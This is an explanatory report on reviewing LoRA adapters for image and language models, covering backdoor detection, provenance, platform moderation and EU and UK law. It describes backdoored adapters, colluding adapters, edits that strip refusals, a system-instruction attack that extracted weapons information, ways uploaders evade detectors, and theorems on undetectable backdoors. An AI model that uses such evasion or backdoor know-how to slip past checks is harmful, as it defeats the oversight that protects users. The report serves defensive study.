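Matching shapes confirm that the new adapter fits the SDXL architecture, but it could have been trained on Pony, Illustrious or another fine-tune of SDXL. If the platform knows which base model the older adapter used, the resemblance suggests that the new one used the same base or a close relative. Good images from running the adapter on SDXL would support the uploader's claim but not prove it.

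If the two adapters had a cosine similarity of 1, copying would be by far the most likely explanation. If it were 0.7, the uploader might have continued training the older adapter, mixed it with another, or trained a new one on the same images. Both makers might also have started from an adapter that was never uploaded to the platform. The older upload could be the derivative, since the dates show only which file reached the platform first.

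The CLIP results give a rough idea of how much a positive test would add. Suppose that one in ten such look-alikes reuses the older adapter and the other nine are independent retrainings. If the test detects 52% of reused adapters and wrongly flags 5% of retrainings, the probability of reuse after a positive result is

(0.1 × 0.52) / (0.1 × 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 54%

The test would have raised the probability from 10% to 54%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation of copying. These error rates come from mixtures of CLIP adapters, so a platform would have to measure its own for SDXL.

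Even proof of copying would not identify the copier, because anyone who downloaded the older adapter could have made the new one. If the older adapter's maker had kept it private, there would be fewer suspects, but they would still include everyone with access to the file.

Similar subjects and settings are not proof that two adapters have the same maker either. Africa and colleagues found that an adapter's nearest neighbour, measured by leading directions, belonged to the same subject category 89.6% of the time. Two unconnected people who train adapters on similar pictures are therefore likely to produce similar weights. Many makers also use the same settings. In the survey of image adapters, 47.4% of those with a known rank had rank 16, and two adapters chosen at random would have the same rank more than a quarter of the time.

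To connect the adapter with a person, the platform would need evidence from outside the weights, such as login records or training files found on someone's computer. Its account records may show who uploaded the adapter, but that person may not have trained it.

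## What can a review of the adapter not establish?

The methods described so far can suggest what an adapter was trained on, whether it resembles known backdoored adapters and which base model it fits, but they cannot show that the model people run is safe. This is partly because the reviewer has only the adapter, but several questions would remain even with every weight of the merged model.

| Open question | Would the full weights answer it? |
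|---|---|
| What does the update do to the model's outputs? | Yes, for the prompts the reviewer tests |
| Is the adapter safe together with other adapters? | Only for the combinations the reviewer tests |
| Did someone edit the base model directly? | Yes, if the original is available for comparison |
| What do the system prompt, chat template and tools add? | No |
| Does the adapter hide behaviour that nobody thinks to test? | Not reliably |
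| Did the uploader alter the adapter to pass the check? | Not reliably |

### The same update on different base models

Many neural networks contain units that calculate a value z from their inputs, then output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an adapter adds 3 to z for a certain prompt. If z is −5 in the base model, the adapter raises it to −2 and the output stays at 0. If z is −1, the adapter raises it to 2, and the output goes from 0 to 2. If z is 4, the output goes from 4 to 7.

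The same addition therefore changes the output by 0, 2 or 3, depending on the value of z, which the adapter file does not contain. Most current language models use smoother functions than max(0, z), but the effect of an addition still depends on the starting value.

This matters most when the base model is unknown or altered. In the earlier example, a company trains adapters on its private version of a public model. A reviewer who loads one of these adapters onto the public version, where z is −5, sees no change and may approve it. But customers use the company's version, where z is −1, and get the new behaviour. The reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject an adapter for behaviour that appears only on the public version.

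An adapter's effect can depend heavily on the base model. In the CLIP experiment, adapters hardly affected any base model but their own. An adapter would probably have some effect on a close relative of the right base model, but the reviewer could not say how much without running both. For image adapters, *Adapters as Data* notes that behaviour is hard to predict before the model generates anything. A reviewer who does not know the base model also cannot be sure which weight-only detector to use, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the model family affected their statistics more than a backdoor did.

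Even with the right base model, the result depends on how strongly the user applies the adapter. Many programs let users choose a multiplier for the update, and *LoRAtorio* (2025), a study of how to combine image adapters, notes that different adapters work best at different strengths. At double strength, the adapter in the example adds 6 instead of 3. A unit with z = −5 then outputs 1, although a test at normal strength showed no change. To determine how an adapter changes the response to a given prompt, a reviewer needs the weights and the settings that people use.

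### Adapters that users combine

For the same reason, approving adapters one at a time does not establish that they are safe together. Two adapters that each add 3 to a unit with z = −5 leave its output at 0 when a user loads either one alone. Loaded together, they add 6, and the output becomes 1. Although the combined update is exactly the sum of the two updates, the change in output is not the sum of their separate effects. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) shows that language-model adapters that look harmless separately can make a model unsafe when a user combines them.

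Combining adapters can also cause failures that no one intended. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to pause work on reusing adapters, analyses two adapters that each change one fact in a simplified language model. It proves that combining them does not give correct answers to questions that depend on both facts. For example, one adapter might teach the model that a company has moved to Lyon, and the other that Lyon has a new mayor. A model with both adapters could answer each question correctly and still get the mayor of the company's home city wrong. This is a failure of accuracy, not safety, but it shows that adapters that pass tests separately can still fail when combined.

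Users still have good reasons to combine adapters. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) describes software that picks suitable language-model adapters for each query. On tasks outside the adapters' own domains, combining three of them worked better than using the single best one. Software like this can change the combination from one query to the next, and may use combinations that no person chose.

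A collection of n adapters for the same base model contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 1,000 adapters, that is 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If each test took ten minutes, as in the earlier example, a hundred processors could test each adapter alone in under two hours. The pairs would take about five weeks and the triples about 32 years. Each additional adapter would add 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples at first, and more as the collection grew. These figures are for one fixed strength per adapter, but users can also vary the strengths.

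Having the full weights does not shorten this list, but it lets the reviewer run any particular combination. A platform could therefore test the combinations that people use most or that a README recommends. Weight-only screening of combined updates would be faster, but the detectors in the earlier sections were trained mainly on single adapters. Africa and colleagues list stacked adapters and repeated fine-tuning among the ways public adapters may differ from the ones they tested.

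Checking adapters individually can still remove some that would spoil any combination. *LoRAtorio* compared two deliberately corrupted image adapters with five clean ones. Both corrupted adapters stood out after a single pass through the model because they changed its predictions a great deal while producing images that matched the prompt poorly. Such a check would not find two adapters that work well alone but badly together. *LoRAtorio* also warns that adapters with stronger activations may dominate a combination, so one adapter can alter the effect of another even when both are sound.

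### Changes that no adapter contains

Many modified models are never published as adapters. Someone can merge an adapter into the base model and publish only the result, fine-tune all the weights, or edit the weights directly. In the Hugging Face table cited in the first section, 47% of the models derived from the 20 most-modified makers' models were not adapters. A platform that screens only adapter files would not examine any of these.

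Edits that remove a model's refusals are the best-known example. In May 2026, the Financial Times investigated software that makes these edits. Its report, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, quotes the software's creator as saying that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for models with their refusals removed.

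Neither figure measures how many people use such models. The first comes from the software's creator and can include repeated or automated downloads. The second counts search results, which may include several versions of the same model. Google told the Financial Times that the removal of refusals is a known technical challenge for all open models.

These altered models also complicate the review of ordinary adapters, because an adapter made for the original model will normally load onto an altered version too. Suppose a platform tests a homework-help adapter on the original model and finds that the model still refuses dangerous requests. A user who loads the same adapter onto an altered version may get answers to those requests. A regulator who receives a complaint about the answers cannot assume that the adapter caused them.

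A reviewer with the complete weights could detect such an edit by subtracting the original model's weights and examining the difference, but this would not reveal changes outside the weights. Many language models come with a chat template, a small piece of code that formats a conversation as the text the model receives. Anyone who edits the template can add instructions to every conversation, and an operator can do the same with a system prompt.

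CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to give information about weapons and cyberattacks by interfering with the model's system instructions. The account is Mindgard's own, and Moonshot had not responded to CBS News. If it is accurate, nobody changed the weights, so comparing them before and after would have found no difference.

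The risk also depends partly on which tools and filters the operator adds, and a reviewer cannot learn this from the adapter or the base model. A model that wrongly outputs a command to delete a file does no damage if it can only produce text, but it can do a lot if the operator has connected it to a file system. Filters can reduce the risk by blocking harmful outputs before users see them.

### Behaviour that nobody thinks to test

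A reviewer with the complete model still has to decide what to look for. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes this problem for image adapters that reproduce a real person, copyrighted material or sexual content without the uploader disclosing it. Some methods compare the base model with the adapted one and list what changed. Training often changes how the model draws related things too, so the list mixes the maker's target with side effects. For example, an adapter trained on photographs of one person in the same kitchen might also change how the model draws kitchens.

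Other methods test whether an adapter contains a particular concept, but the reviewer has to name the concept first. A platform that tested for a list of celebrities would not detect that an adapter had been trained on a private individual's photographs without consent. Finding a concept also does not prove that the maker intended to teach it, since it may be a side effect of training.

Tests for triggers in language models have the same weakness. Lelle notes that the computation needed to run an adapter on a list of phrases grows in proportion to the list's length, and the test works only if the list overlaps with the unknown trigger or phrases close to it. A longer list is more likely to do so, but a negative result cannot rule out a trigger, however long the list is.

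### Uploaders who try to pass the check

Most published detectors have been tested only on adapters whose makers did not try to evade detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state this assumption and call robustness against adaptive attackers an open problem. They expect that making the update less conspicuous would also make the backdoor less effective, but they did not test this.

Sun and colleagues tested whether altered adapters could evade PEFTGuard, using backdoored film-review adapters for Llama-2-7B and several methods of alteration. In one mild setting, the adapters kept working and none escaped detection. In the strongest settings, every adapter escaped under two of the methods and 86.8% did under a third. But the adapters that escaped became notably worse at both their ordinary task and producing the attacker's response, which Sun and colleagues consider a considerable drawback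 for the attacker.

The result supports the idea of a trade-off, but only for the methods tested. Another method might evade the detector with less damage to the adapter. An attacker may also accept the damage, because a backdoor that works one time in three could still be enough to get a single malicious message past a company's filter.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers tampered with the last layer of a face-recognition network and showed that an attacker could evade tests based on the rank or singular values of the changed weights. Several detectors for LoRA adapters use the same kind of statistics, so attackers may be able to evade them too.

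For image adapters, the evidence is thinner, since Africa and colleagues withheld the details of the evasion techniques that worked against u₁.

An uploader with no technical insight can keep submitting different versions of a harmful adapter until one passes. If a detector catches 90% of harmful adapters and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The true probability is probably lower, because versions of the same adapter are likely to get similar scores. A platform can lower it further by limiting how often an account may resubmit after a rejection.

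### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Cryptographers have asked whether better detectors could solve the problem in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from one that an honest maker trained in the same way. If t is the share of backdoored models that a detector flags and f is its false-positive rate, this means that

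t − f ≤ ε

for every efficient detector, where ε is extremely small. The AUROC can then be at most 1/2 + ε − ε²/2. If ε were 0.01, no detector could score above 0.51, and one with a false-positive rate of 1% would catch at most 2% of the backdoored models.

Their first theorem covers any classifier, but only against reviewers who send inputs to the model and study its answers. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Someone who reads the weights may be able to see the backdoor, but even then could not efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A reviewer might therefore have good reason to suspect a model and still be unable to demonstrate any bad behaviour.

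The second theorem applies even if the reviewer has all the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower group of models, which have a single hidden layer with fixed, randomly generated weights and train only the final layer. The theorem assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A variant for a different type of unit assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements.

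Bogdanov and colleagues extend the second type of result to deeper networks. The table compares the three.

| Result | Models covered | What the reviewer can use | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | All weights and training data | Lattice problems (or sparse PCA) are hard |
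| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | All weights and unlimited computing power | None |

The three conditions in the last row are restrictive. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the remaining layers must not magnify or shrink differences by much. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, ε is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers to 100 gives an ε of about 0.01. The backdoor is also unusual because it lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues show, under a cryptographic assumption, that nobody else can find such inputs efficiently.

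They also point out that in the lattice-based version of the earlier work, people without the secret key can efficiently produce misleading inputs at least as strong as those made with it. The backdoor would be undetectable but would give its owner no real advantage.

None of these theorems covers LoRA updates. In the two results where the reviewer has all the weights, the attacker controls the random numbers in the network's first layer. Someone who uploads an adapter starts from a base model someone else trained and can only add a low-rank change to it. The first theorem lets the attacker add new parts to the network, which an ordinary LoRA adapter cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second result a proof of concept because developers usually train all of a network's layers further.

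An adapter file also isolates the entire change to the base model, which gives the reviewer an advantage that the theorems do not consider. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data, the method used in most of the adapter experiments described earlier, are probably detectable. None of this rules out an undetectable backdoor in a low-rank update.

Later theoretical work covers models closer to those people use. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2026 result that relies on sparse PCA and applies to image classifiers that are already trained. They also cite a result for a class of language models, but describe its construction as far from practical. It requires even the honest models to contain disguised program code, so we can infer little from it about ordinary models.

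If detection can fail in principle, a user might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues examine three ways to do this, all with limitations. Further training may not help, because they prove that an attacker can build a network that such training leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the answers works only if the user knows roughly how much a trigger alters the input. A proof that the maker followed the agreed training procedure must also cover the random numbers, because in the second theorem the attacker changes only these numbers. The same requirement applies to proofs of LoRA training such as *zkLoRA*, described in the previous section, if a reviewer wanted to use them to rule out backdoors.

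### When imperfect screening still helps

Even an imperfect detector can help a platform make better use of its reviewers. Africa and colleagues propose using their scores to prioritise adapters for review, alongside checks of descriptions and checks for known illegal images. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 adapters, of which 20 are harmful, and its staff can examine 100 closely. If they choose at random, they will find 0.2 harmful adapters on average, or one for every 500 examined.

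A detector that catches 60% of harmful adapters with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 112 adapters, of which 12 are harmful. If the staff examined 100 of the flagged adapters, they would find about 11 harmful ones. They would still find about six if half of the uploaders whose adapters were previously caught learned to evade the detector.

Flagged adapters are more likely than average to be harmful whenever t is greater than f, by the formula for correct flags given earlier. When t equals f, flagging is no better than choosing adapters at random. When t is less than f, the detector steers reviewers away from the adapters they should examine. PEFTGuard would have done this with the AdaLoRA adapters, since it scored every backdoored one below every harmless one. A platform therefore needs to keep examining some adapters at random, including unflagged ones, to notice if its detector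 has stopped working.

The benefit also depends on how the platform treats adapters that pass. If the platform keeps its other checks, a harmful adapter that the review misses is no more dangerous than before. If it labels the adapter "safe" or stops testing unflagged uploads, users may trust a harmful adapter they would otherwise have avoided.

An uploader whose adapter fails screening can merge it into the base model and publish the result, unless the platform also checks complete models. Many will not go to that trouble, particularly if they did not mean to deceive anyone and only failed to describe their adapter properly. The argument that screening is an obstacle is therefore strongest for careless uploaders and casual misuse.

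Adapter review is weakest against an attacker who needs only one adapter to pass, such as someone who wants a backdoor in one company's security filter. Even if the detector found nothing suspicious, that company would have to limit the damage a compromised filter could do, or train its own adapter. Review helps more when the harm is spread across many adapters. If 50 people upload adapters that imitate a real person without consent, stopping 30 of them prevents much of the harm.

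## What do platforms and regulators require, and what should they ask to see with the adapter?

Hugging Face and Civitai check files for malicious code and forbid certain kinds of model. Their published descriptions of file scanning do not mention analysing what an adapter's weights have learned. EU law mostly concerns the systems and images people make with adapters, while the UK has also moved to criminalise some of the tools. A reviewer who wants more than the file will usually have to ask the uploader.

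### Malware scans and learned behaviour

Hugging Face scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV each time someone changes a repository, the folder that holds a model's files (*Malware Scanning*). ClamAV does not catch attacks that use pickle, the older file format that can run code when opened, so a second scan lists the functions that a pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones (*Pickle Scanning*). Hugging Face warns that this scan is not foolproof. Files are also scanned by two outside companies, JFrog, whose tool looks for malicious code inside model files (*Third-party scanner*), and Protect AI, whose tool Hugging Face describes as similar. Civitai's developer documentation also includes a ClamAV scan, named *ModelClamScan*.

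These scans all protect the computer that opens the file. A backdoored adapter in the safetensors format contains numbers and labels but no code to run, so it should pass them all. Hugging Face would mark it "ok", which is correct about malware, but a user could easily think it means the model itself is safe. A label such as "no malware found" would be harder to misread.

Either company may analyse weights without saying so. Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote that some organisations might start using Gaussian probing, the activation-based method described earlier, around the time their paper came out, in partnership with the child-safety organisation Thorn. They also report that Civitai uses concept unlearning to stop its own online image generator from producing child abuse material. This does not protect against an adapter that someone downloads and runs at home. Civitai still relied on users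 and outside organisations to notify it of harmful models among its uploads.

### What the hosts forbid and how they find it

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" beforehand to minimise the risk of their content helping to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove content and suspend accounts.

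Hugging Face changed its terms after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, pressed for stronger ones. eSafety reports that Australians had downloaded models from hosts such as Hugging Face and used them to make exploitation material, including images of real children. The new terms require uploaders to reduce these risks, and Hugging Face must enforce them if it learns of a breach from user reports or its own safety work. eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if a company fails to comply with an industry code or standard. This gives Hugging Face a strong reason to act on breaches it knows about, but the requirements do not specify that it must inspect weights to find others.

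According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. In the most serious cases, such as an adapter suspected of producing child abuse material, a public report could lead other people to the file, so platforms should accept such reports privately.

In May 2025 Civitai went further and announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, whether or not the content was sexual. According to *Policy Update* (2025), the immediate reason was that payment companies required this for talks to continue. Users responded by copying the models elsewhere, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

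Files copied without changes keep the same hash, a short code calculated from their contents, so a list of hashes from Civitai could have helped Hugging Face recognise the copies. But the two companies would also have needed the same rule, because Civitai's ban covered harmless portraits that another host might allow.

Before the ban, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many were LoRA adapters, which can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes to make on a consumer computer. The downloads show that a file can spread widely while a platform waits for complaints, though they don't measure how many abusive images people made.

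Checking every adapter by hand would also take a lot of labor. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report that hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs were trained through Civitai in a single month. Not all of these become public, but if makers uploaded 200,000 a month and a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 16,700 hours a month, or roughly 100 full-time staff. This workload is the practical reason to automate screening, even with the error rates described in the section on backdoors.

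### When an adapter's maker becomes a model provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Someone who modifies one of these models can become a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the indicative threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

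Ordinary adapters come nowhere near this threshold. A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about

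6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Training an adapter for the same model on 10 million tokens would take at most about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The real figure is lower because LoRA does not calculate changes to the frozen weights. The threshold is 500,000 times higher, so the maker would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

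The guidelines also set a fallback threshold for makers who do not know and cannot estimate how much computing the original model took. For a general-purpose model outside the Act's highest-risk class, it is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². This is still nearly 8,000 times what the example adapter needs, and corresponds to training on about 79 billion tokens.

The threshold reasonably spares small developers paperwork meant for large ones, but it has little to do with harm. The makers of most adapters, including harmful ones, will not become model providers under the Act, so a platform that wants a training-data summary for the adapters it reviews would have to require one in its own terms.

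### How the EU's new bans reach adapters

The AI Act's prohibitions apply regardless of how much computing is used. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, adds a ban that applies from 2 December 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes the ban as covering AI systems designed to create sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, and systems without reasonable safeguards against creating them. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the package entered into force on 27 July.

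The AI Act's ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system, not a system itself. A website that loads an undressing adapter and lets visitors upload photographs would appear to fall under the ban. An adapter offered only as a download probably would not, because the user still has to combine it with a base model and software. Regulators and courts may apply the ban more broadly to someone who supplies the adapter with instructions for building the whole service.

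Hosts that also run applications are more exposed. Hugging Face offers Spaces, small web applications that let visitors use a model in their browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of checking their outputs, and none checked prompts or input images, though this review would not detect safeguards outside the Space's own code. They then asked nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied with one plain request.

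The same study recorded what people asked for by setting up image-editing Spaces that logged requests and returned an error instead of a picture. Over a week, the Spaces collected 1,081 different submissions, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor. The 73% may be inflated, because people looking for an undressing tool may try many Spaces and reword their request after an error. Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces for sexual content, but that does not rule out inflation from repeated attempts. The requests do show that a host cannot assume people will use an unlabelled image editor only for ordinary editing.

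It is less clear whether the ban would treat a Space's author or Hugging Face as responsible for the Space, since the author writes the application but Hugging Face runs it on its own service. According to MLex, the European Commission has said it is examining the findings and pointed to both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

Under the Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it has to act promptly once it does know. The law bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users upload. A platform that voluntarily screens adapters in good faith does not lose its protection from liability simply for doing so. Given how many flags are wrong, a detector's score alone would probably not count as knowledge of illegal content, but a staff member's finding that an adapter is illegal probably would.

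EU Directive 2024/1385 requires member states to criminalise creating or altering sexual images of people without their consent and then making them available to the public. The offence concerns the images rather than an adapter that could produce them, although sharing such an adapter might count as assisting under national law.

### The UK's offence and authorised testing

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes electronic information made or adapted for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. An adapter file trained for that purpose fits this definition even if nobody has loaded it onto a base model.

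A platform that keeps a suspected file for analysis, or sends it to a university for a second opinion, could therefore be possessing or supplying what the offence covers. Staff would need legal advice before copying the file. An ordinary image generator that someone could misuse is a different case, because the offence depends on what the maker made or adapted the tool for. The reviewer needs evidence of the maker's purpose, and a high score from an age detector provides little.

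In November 2025 the government announced an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse material. This could make it easier to check detectors against real abuse adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues could do this only through authorised organisations, and Africa and colleagues did not do it. The authorisation would not extend to every platform employee or academic, so most hosts would still have to refer a suspected adapter to someone else. Both the offence and the testing provision apply only once they are in force, and testers must also stay within the terms of their authorisation.

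### Four things to ask for

A platform can ask for more than the law requires, and a regulator investigating a complaint can often ask for more than a platform can.

| Item | What it helps to settle | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Name and hash of the exact base model | Which model the reviewer should run | Whether the maker really trained on it |
| Summary of the training data | Which subjects and behaviours to test first | Whether the summary is complete or true |
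| Clean reference adapter | Which features of the weights come from the ordinary training setup | Whether the maker produced the reference honestly |
| Signed origin | Who vouches for this exact file | Who trained it, and whether it is safe |

The hash of the base model is the easiest item to provide, and asking for it should be routine. Most makers start from a public model, so a platform could fill in the hash automatically when they select it. Some adapters are trained on a compressed copy of the base, in which case the maker should also record how they compressed it. A company may object to handing over a private base model, but it could let the reviewer send prompts to the merged model instead. The reviewer would then have to trust that the company had connected the right model.

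A training-data summary raises stronger privacy objections. If a clinic trains an adapter on patient letters, even a short description of unusual cases could identify someone, as could a list of the people in a set of private photographs. The maker can often limit the summary to the sources, broad categories, number of examples and any trigger words, and share the details only with a regulator under confidentiality. A dishonest maker can lie, but the reviewer can still compare the summary with the weights and outputs. If an adapter is described as a landscape style but consistently scores as faces, it would deserve a closer look.

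A clean reference adapter is trained on the same base with the same settings, but without the data in question. For instance, the maker of a security filter could train a second version on examples that an independent person had checked. Differences between the two adapters would be easier to interpret than a score based on unrelated adapters from research datasets. One reference may not be enough, since Lelle found that changing the random seed could hide the effect of poisoning on a larger model. Several references with different seeds would help, but training them would take several times as much compute.

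Training four reference adapters would take an hour at the 15 minutes that Hawkins and colleagues report for a simple image adapter. A company whose training run took a week would need a month on the same hardware. A clean reference is also hard to define for an adapter that teaches one face or one style, because removing the data in question would leave nothing to train on. In that case, the platform could train its own references on comparable lawful data.

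The main objection to signatures (the section on provenance explains their limits) is that makers lose their anonymity. People who make political satire or lawful sexual content may have good reasons to hide their legal names. A platform could accept a key registered to a pseudonym, which would link a maker's uploads without revealing the maker's identity. A regulator with legal authority could still ask the platform for its account records.

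Requiring all four items from everyone would burden many hobbyists and encourage them to publish elsewhere, as happened with the models that moved from Civitai. Platforms should instead require only the base hash from every uploader, and request the other items for flagged adapters and sensitive uses such as security filters or medical advice. They should not presume that uploaders who refuse are guilty, but they could decline to recommend those uploaders' adapters for sensitive uses.

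### One adapter through a review

Suppose an illustrator uploads an adapter for SDXL, described as a watercolour style for children's books. The platform first confirms that the file is in the safetensors format and runs the malware scan. It compares the file's hash with those of adapters it has removed, then compares the updates themselves to catch disguised copies. Arc en Ciel, a smaller host, already hashes its local files and allows normal downloads only after a clean scan. The base model's hash matches that of the publisher's SDXL file, so the platform knows which detector to use.

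Weight-only screening then gives the adapter a probability of 0.85 for "child", above the platform's threshold of 0.7. Lawful pictures of children can produce such a score, so the score is not evidence of sexual content. The platform pauses downloads and sends the case to a trained reviewer.

The next step depends on what the reviewer suspects. Because this case concerns child abuse material, the reviewer generates no pictures, even from innocent prompts. If the platform's lawyers have approved Gaussian probing, staff can use it to get a second score. Otherwise, a case that still looks serious goes to an authorised organisation. If the flag had concerned a backdoor in a language model or an imitation of an actor's ordinary portrait, the reviewer could run the named base model with and without the adapter and compare the outputs.

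The decision also needs evidence from outside the file. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model whose file name did not reveal a pornographic purpose, but whose directory was full of models clearly made for one. Under *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub similarly considers how a software project is configured and marketed. Here, the reviewer looks at the illustrator's description, sample pictures and other uploads, and finds nothing to support the suspicion. Uploaders' labels are weak evidence in either direction, since Suriyakumar and colleagues report that many adapters labelled as safe for work are trained on sexual content.

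The reviewer must also know which rule the adapter would break. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that whether an adapter counts as harmful depends partly on what the platform tolerates. For example, a site may allow adult content but ban anything sexual involving minors. They warn that automated filtering without clear policies and human oversight could drift towards censorship. The reviewer should therefore never give a score as the reason for removing an adapter. The reviewer needs to name the rule, describe the evidence and record what is still unknown.

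If an overcautious reviewer blocks the adapter anyway, the platform should tell the illustrator which rule it applied and that an automated score played a part. It should not reveal the exact score, because that would help other uploaders adjust their files until they pass. A different staff member should hear the appeal. GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* gives users up to six months to appeal a moderation decision. The Digital Services Act also requires larger platforms to accept complaints for at least six months, and does not let them decide those complaints by automated means alone.

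The illustrator sends a training-data summary and offers to show the 40 original paintings behind the adapter. The second reviewer compares the paintings with the sample pictures, finds the account convincing and restores the file. The paintings do not prove that the adapter contains nothing else, but the platform's only evidence of abuse was a score that the paintings explain. The platform can add the adapter to its calibration set as a harmless example, to help the detector distinguish a children's-book style from the material it is meant to find.
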